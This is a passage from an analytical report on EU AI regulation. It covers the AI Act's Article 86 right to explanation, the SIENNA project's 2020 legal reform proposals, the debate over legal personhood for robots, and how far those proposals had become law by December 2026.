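Article 86 of the AI Act adds another right to explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most credit-scoring systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out. The right exists only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it.

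Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act does not require the decision to be fully automated. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) describes this as its main value. For example, if a public body uses an algorithm to pick out people suspected of fraud and officials then investigate them, the GDPR right often would not apply, but Article 86 could. AlgoSoc also warns that companies may avoid the duty to explain by arguing that their system is not high-risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026) explains that providers assess this themselves. This should not affect Marta, since a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk under the Act.

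It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the Act, including this article, has applied since 2 August 2026 under *Article 113*. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but did not change Article 86. Another provision in the regulation, which may matter more, says that the Act covers high-risk systems in use before the postponed rules start only if their design changes significantly after that date. Those earlier systems include every credit-scoring system in use in late 2026. On this wording, Marta probably could not rely on Article 86 before December 2027, and she might never be able to use it against an old system that nobody redesigns. A court could still decide otherwise.

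The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, may help more with loans. When a lender's credit check involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a human to intervene, get a clear explanation and request a review of the decision, even if the check is only partly automated.

So the gap in contestability is much smaller for borrowers than it was in 2020. It remains wider for people who face partly automated decisions in other areas, such as welfare or hiring, where Article 86 will at best give them an explanation, without a right to have anyone reconsider the decision. Cost and time are also serious obstacles, and few people in Marta's position could wait for a car as long as OQ's case took. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023, after which her case still had to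 go back to the German court.

The GDPR right may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 that would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. In mid-August 2026, Kowalski reported that the European Parliament was still considering the draft.

### Later responses to the article

In March 2021, Segerdahl presented the article as the kind of broad overview the field needed. His university, Uppsala, took part in SIENNA, so this is closer to a colleague's recommendation than to an independent review. He does identify the article's main use, which is to show side by side problems that specialists tend to study separately. However, the article covers ten issues, which leaves limited room for each.

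Chaudhary and Nidhi discuss similar topics under a very similar title. They too call for a broad overview and ask what the gaps are and how to make people less vulnerable, but they write far more about discrimination. They separate several sources of bias that a general review might treat as one, such as samples that leave out part of the population, surveys that one group abandons more often than another, and analysts who look for evidence of what they already believe.

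## What changes to the law did SIENNA recommend, and which have been made?

SIENNA proposed changes to the law in deliverable D5.6, which it submitted on 30 July 2020. Rodrigues, Nicole Santiago and Anaïs Rességuier of Trilateral Research wrote the part on AI and robotics. They started from the project's legal analysis and added a limited review of policy papers and research. They presented draft proposals to academics, regulators and other experts at a webinar on 17 June 2020 and revised them in response to comments. This left only six weeks before submission, and Siemaszko and colleagues acknowledge that they could not examine every action in detail.

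The AI part has three tables, one each for international, EU and national law, with 66 actions in total. Each row gives a desired change, a specific action, the body best placed to take it, a priority level and the likely obstacles. For example, one action is for the European Commission and its expert group on liability to clarify what counts as a "product" in the Product Liability Directive. It has priority level 2, and the obstacle is doubt about whether it would have much effect on liability law across Europe.

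The priority level shows how soon an action is needed: within 12 months (level 1), two years (level 2), three to five years (level 3) or five to ten years (level 4). It does not reflect how feasible the action is. Ten of the 21 international actions are level 1, compared with four of the 29 EU actions, although international law usually changes most slowly. It is also odd that SIENNA wanted an EU framework for AI within 12 months but allowed two years to define "high-risk" AI, because the framework would depend on that definition.

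### Why ethics was not enough

D5.6 was meant to create legal conditions in which SIENNA's ethical proposals could work. The law can do this by requiring an ethics review, or by protecting privacy, equality and similar values without calling them ethical values. It can also work through wider policy, for instance if competition authorities protect privacy by restricting dominant companies' access to data.

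Siemaszko and colleagues wanted binding law partly because of "ethics washing", where a company makes false claims about its ethical values to prevent, delay or weaken regulation. They doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough, since these lack outside accountability, sanctions and redress. If a company promises that its hiring software is fair, a rejected applicant usually can't sue it for breaking an ethical principle.

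Rességuier and Rodrigues took this criticism further in *AI ethics should not remain toothless!* (2020). Segerdahl explains that they mainly objected to treating ethics as a softer kind of law, because a fixed list of principles does not help people notice new problems, such as new forms of surveillance or dependence on technology. They wanted ethicists to work closely with the social sciences to keep renewing people's ability to see such problems. On this view, ethicists find the problems and lawmakers set enforceable limits. That seems sensible, but it only works if lawmakers act on what the ethicists find.

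### The main proposals

SIENNA's researchers did not think that AI needed a new international human rights framework. They wanted the UN committees that oversee existing treaties to explain how those treaties apply to AI. A new AI treaty was only level 4. The obstacles listed were a long process, a lack of global consensus and concern about complicating human rights law further. Some of the people consulted doubted that human rights treaties needed changing at all, and preferred changes to related laws such as product liability.

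The urgent international actions included bans on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, and on AI-based racial profiling. A more unusual proposal would have required applicants for AI patents to declare that their inventions do not violate fundamental human rights. The authors expected extreme resistance from industry, and no such requirement exists as of late 2026.

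SIENNA's most urgent proposals for the EU were a specific regulatory framework for AI and robotics, a ban on large-scale scoring of individuals, limits on biometric surveillance, and a review of how companies handle complaints. The project also recommended prohibiting AI-based racial profiling "by default", with strict controls wherever it was still used. Less urgent proposals included a European AI agency, a clearer definition of "product", and a fund to compensate people for robot damage that insurance does not cover. It also recommended extending EU discrimination law to more characteristics, such as financial status.

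SIENNA's *Enhancing EU legal frameworks for AI & robotics* (2020) summarised these proposals for the EU institutions in four pages. It highlighted the urgent ones but left out the priority levels and the obstacles to each action. Policymakers who read only this brief could not tell that SIENNA saw the compensation fund as a task for three to five years later.

SIENNA recommended that national parliaments prohibit automated facial recognition in public places and review its existing use. It also recommended that governments check whether new autonomous weapons would break international law. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already have to do this for any new weapon. The recommendation to create a public register of government algorithms was level 3. In its 2021 brief for national policymakers, SIENNA added that the register should cover areas such as policing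 and criminal justice.

### Should a robot be a legal person?

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. Siemaszko and colleagues advised the EU not to pursue this for now. They relied on Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who had argued that the difficulty of holding electronic persons accountable outweighs the doubtful moral interests that the status might protect.

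A delivery company, for example, could arrange for each of its robots to be a legal person with €500 in assets. If a robot broke a pedestrian's leg, the pedestrian would have a claim against the robot, which could not pay, and the company could deny that it owed the debt. Courts sometimes make the people who control a company pay when those people have abused its separate legal status, but courts might not do so for a robot. Siemaszko and colleagues add that legal personhood is a matter for national law, that it is politically divisive, and that it could reduce human responsibility for harm.

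In *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, Pagallo (2018) argues that scholars and policymakers often confuse legal personhood with legal agenthood. An agent can act with legal effect for somebody else without having rights of its own. If a company's purchasing software orders 4,000 chairs instead of 40, rules on agenthood could determine whether the order binds the company, which would owe any debt. Pagallo wanted policymakers to consider new forms of accountability for what robots do, and to set aside full personhood in the medium term.

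The best case for electronic personhood does not depend on robots being conscious. Companies are legal persons without being conscious, and the law can give an entity only the rights and duties it needs. A parliament could require every care robot to have its own insured fund and let an injured patient claim against the robot. The patient would not have to prove that the manufacturer, software supplier or hospital was at fault. This would help most if the robot had learned the dangerous behaviour and nobody had been negligent. Setting a minimum size for the fund would prevent the €500 problem.

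But compulsory insurance can achieve the same result without making the robot a person, as in Britain's scheme for self-driving cars. Electronic personhood would therefore add little for victims unless a robot had no identifiable owner or operator, so SIENNA's advice still looks right. However, that advice fits badly with one row of the international table, where SIENNA asks UN bodies to clarify whether human rights apply to robotics and notes that this may require a new definition of "human".

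The European Parliament has since moved away from its own idea of giving AI legal personality, and said in an October 2020 resolution on civil liability that AI systems have none. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws ruling out legal personhood for AI.

### The worry about innovation

Members of SIENNA's citizen panels, especially in Germany, worried that EU rules could slow technological progress and make Europe less competitive if other regions did not adopt similar rules. Webinar participants raised the same concern. But the panels widely thought regulation was necessary, even while a technology was still being developed.

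Siemaszko and colleagues replied only that the issue "needs further deliberation". Elsewhere they recommend flexible rules for particular sectors or uses, and say that regulators should know when not to regulate. As in their later review of method, they warn against declaring existing law outdated too quickly, here because companies can use such claims to lobby for special rules that are more lenient than the ordinary law. This is good general advice, but they do not estimate what the proposals would cost or say which to drop if the cost proved too high. The worry later affected the AI Act, since the Commission presented the 2025 proposals that led to the Act's postponements as a way to make European companies more competitive.

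### Which proposals have become law?

The table compares ten proposals with where things stood in December 2026. Each deadline is the latest date that fits the proposal's priority level, counting from July 2020.

| Proposal | Level and deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU framework for AI | 1, July 2021 | The AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Its main high-risk rules start in December 2027. |
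| Ban on large-scale scoring | 1, July 2021 | The AI Act has banned some social scoring since February 2025. |
| Limits on biometric surveillance | 1, July 2021 | The AI Act has restricted live facial recognition by police since February 2025. |
| European AI agency | 2, July 2022 | The AI Office opened in 2024 as part of the Commission. |
| Human rights impact assessments | 3, July 2025 | Some users of high-risk AI must carry them out from December 2027. |
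| Clearer definition of "product" | 2, July 2022 | New EU liability rules include software from 9 December 2026. |
| EU compensation fund for robot damage | 3, July 2025 | There is no such fund. |
| Register of government algorithms | 3, July 2025 | The UK and the Netherlands have public registers. |
| New AI treaty | 4, July 2030 | The Council of Europe adopted one in May 2024. |
| Ban on lethal autonomous weapons | 1, July 2021 | There is no ban. Governments have agreed to start drafting rules. |

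The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nine months after D5.6. Proposing the law was the step the Commission controlled, and it did so within SIENNA's 12-month timeframe. Parliament and the member states took another three years to agree on the text.

The Act also bans less than SIENNA wanted. It prohibits social scoring only if the score leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context. Credit scoring like that in Marta's case remains legal as a high-risk use. Police may use live facial recognition in public to find missing people, prevent a specific threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in certain serious crimes. They normally need advance approval from a court or an independent authority.

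The EU AI Act prohibits most systems that infer a person's race from biometric data, as well as using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, but there is no general ban on AI-based racial profiling. The EU's equality directives still do not protect people on the basis of financial status.

SIENNA asked the Commission to encourage impact assessments. The Act goes further and makes them compulsory for public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Other companies that use high-risk AI don't have to do them.

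National bans on facial recognition have made less progress. Siemaszko and colleagues pointed to a bill in the UK Parliament that would have suspended the technology's use in public places. The bill never became law, and British police now use live facial recognition on the street. The registers of algorithms are more promising, but police use of AI may stay largely hidden because the law enforcement entries in the AI Act's EU database of high-risk systems will not be public.

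The 2024 Product Liability Directive largely does what SIENNA recommended on defective products. It treats software as a product, and a court can order a company to disclose evidence if the injured person has a plausible claim. But it covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so the 1985 directive still applies to earlier products. There is no EU fund for people who cannot get compensation, but the directive allows member states to use or create national schemes for victims of defective products when no company is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

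In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that somebody's fault in using AI had caused harm. It could have helped people who had suffered discrimination but no injury or property damage, whom product liability law does not cover. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement. People who suffer such discrimination still depend on data protection law, equality law and national rules on fault.

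The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, well before SIENNA's deadline for an AI treaty, although the treaty was among the lowest priorities. The convention needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, to enter into force. It mostly applies existing principles of human rights, democracy and the rule of law to AI, which is close to the clarification SIENNA wanted. It is also rather weak, because states do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and for private companies they may choose other measures instead of applying its obligations directly.

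UN committees produced some of the requested guidance even sooner. In late 2020, the committee on racial discrimination published a recommendation on racial profiling that deals with algorithms, and in March 2021 the committee on children's rights published guidance on the digital environment. Both came within SIENNA's 12-month timeframe, but neither is binding.

Autonomous weapons are the clearest case of delay. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to draft the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The agreement is closer to another SIENNA proposal, to develop the framework for such weapons further, which was only level 3.

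### Did SIENNA influence any of this?

No source used here shows that SIENNA changed a law. The EU was already discussing many of the project's EU-level proposals. In 2019, the Commission's expert group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals, and in February 2020 the Commission set out plans for an AI law in a white paper. Siemaszko and colleagues drew on both documents and acknowledged that the EU was already considering their urgent priorities to some extent. The similarities between D5.6 and the AI Act may therefore mostly reflect these shared sources.

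Rodrigues, Resseguier and colleagues (2021) give the project's own account of its influence in *Sustainability plan*. They list seven responses to public consultations between May and November 2020. One was a joint response with SHERPA, another EU-funded project on the ethics of AI, to a draft report by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. The two projects wanted protection from harm to be the main objective, a definition of high-risk AI that took unintended consequences into account, and an accessible way to complain and obtain redress.

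The European Parliament adopted the resulting resolution, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), that October by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. In it, Parliament called on the Commission to propose legislation setting out a comprehensive framework of ethical principles and legal obligations. The resolution was not itself a law, and Rodrigues and colleagues do not claim that the joint comments changed it.

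Rodrigues and colleagues write that the revised draft of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics contained many of SIENNA's suggestions. For example, it added "do no harm" as the first principle, stopped presenting trustworthiness as a separate value, and included a recommendation on redress. SIENNA may well have contributed to these changes, but others could have asked for the same things, and the project did not compare its response with theirs. For UNICEF's guidance on AI and children, which like the UNESCO recommendation is not binding, Rodrigues and colleagues say only that three points in UNICEF's summary of the responses reflect what SIENNA wrote.

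The project emailed its EU policy brief to contacts in the main EU institutions and its national brief to policymakers in 39 countries. By 30 March 2021, people had downloaded the EU brief 200 times and the national one 78 times. Rodrigues and colleagues also report that *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), a study by the European Parliament's research service, cited D4.2. This suggests that the research reached people close to lawmaking, but it doesn't show that the research affected any provision.

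SIENNA's influence is clearest in research funding. Rodrigues and colleagues report that its "ethics by design" framework, a method for including ethical requirements from the start of development, became the recommended approach for AI projects in the EU's Horizon Europe programme. In March 2021, the project also trained Commission staff and outside ethics experts to use the framework.

The authors recognised that their contract with the Commission had not strongly emphasised influencing policy and that some of the proposals were finished late. Their account ends in June 2021, three years before the EU adopted the AI Act, so it could not cover any later influence on the final text.
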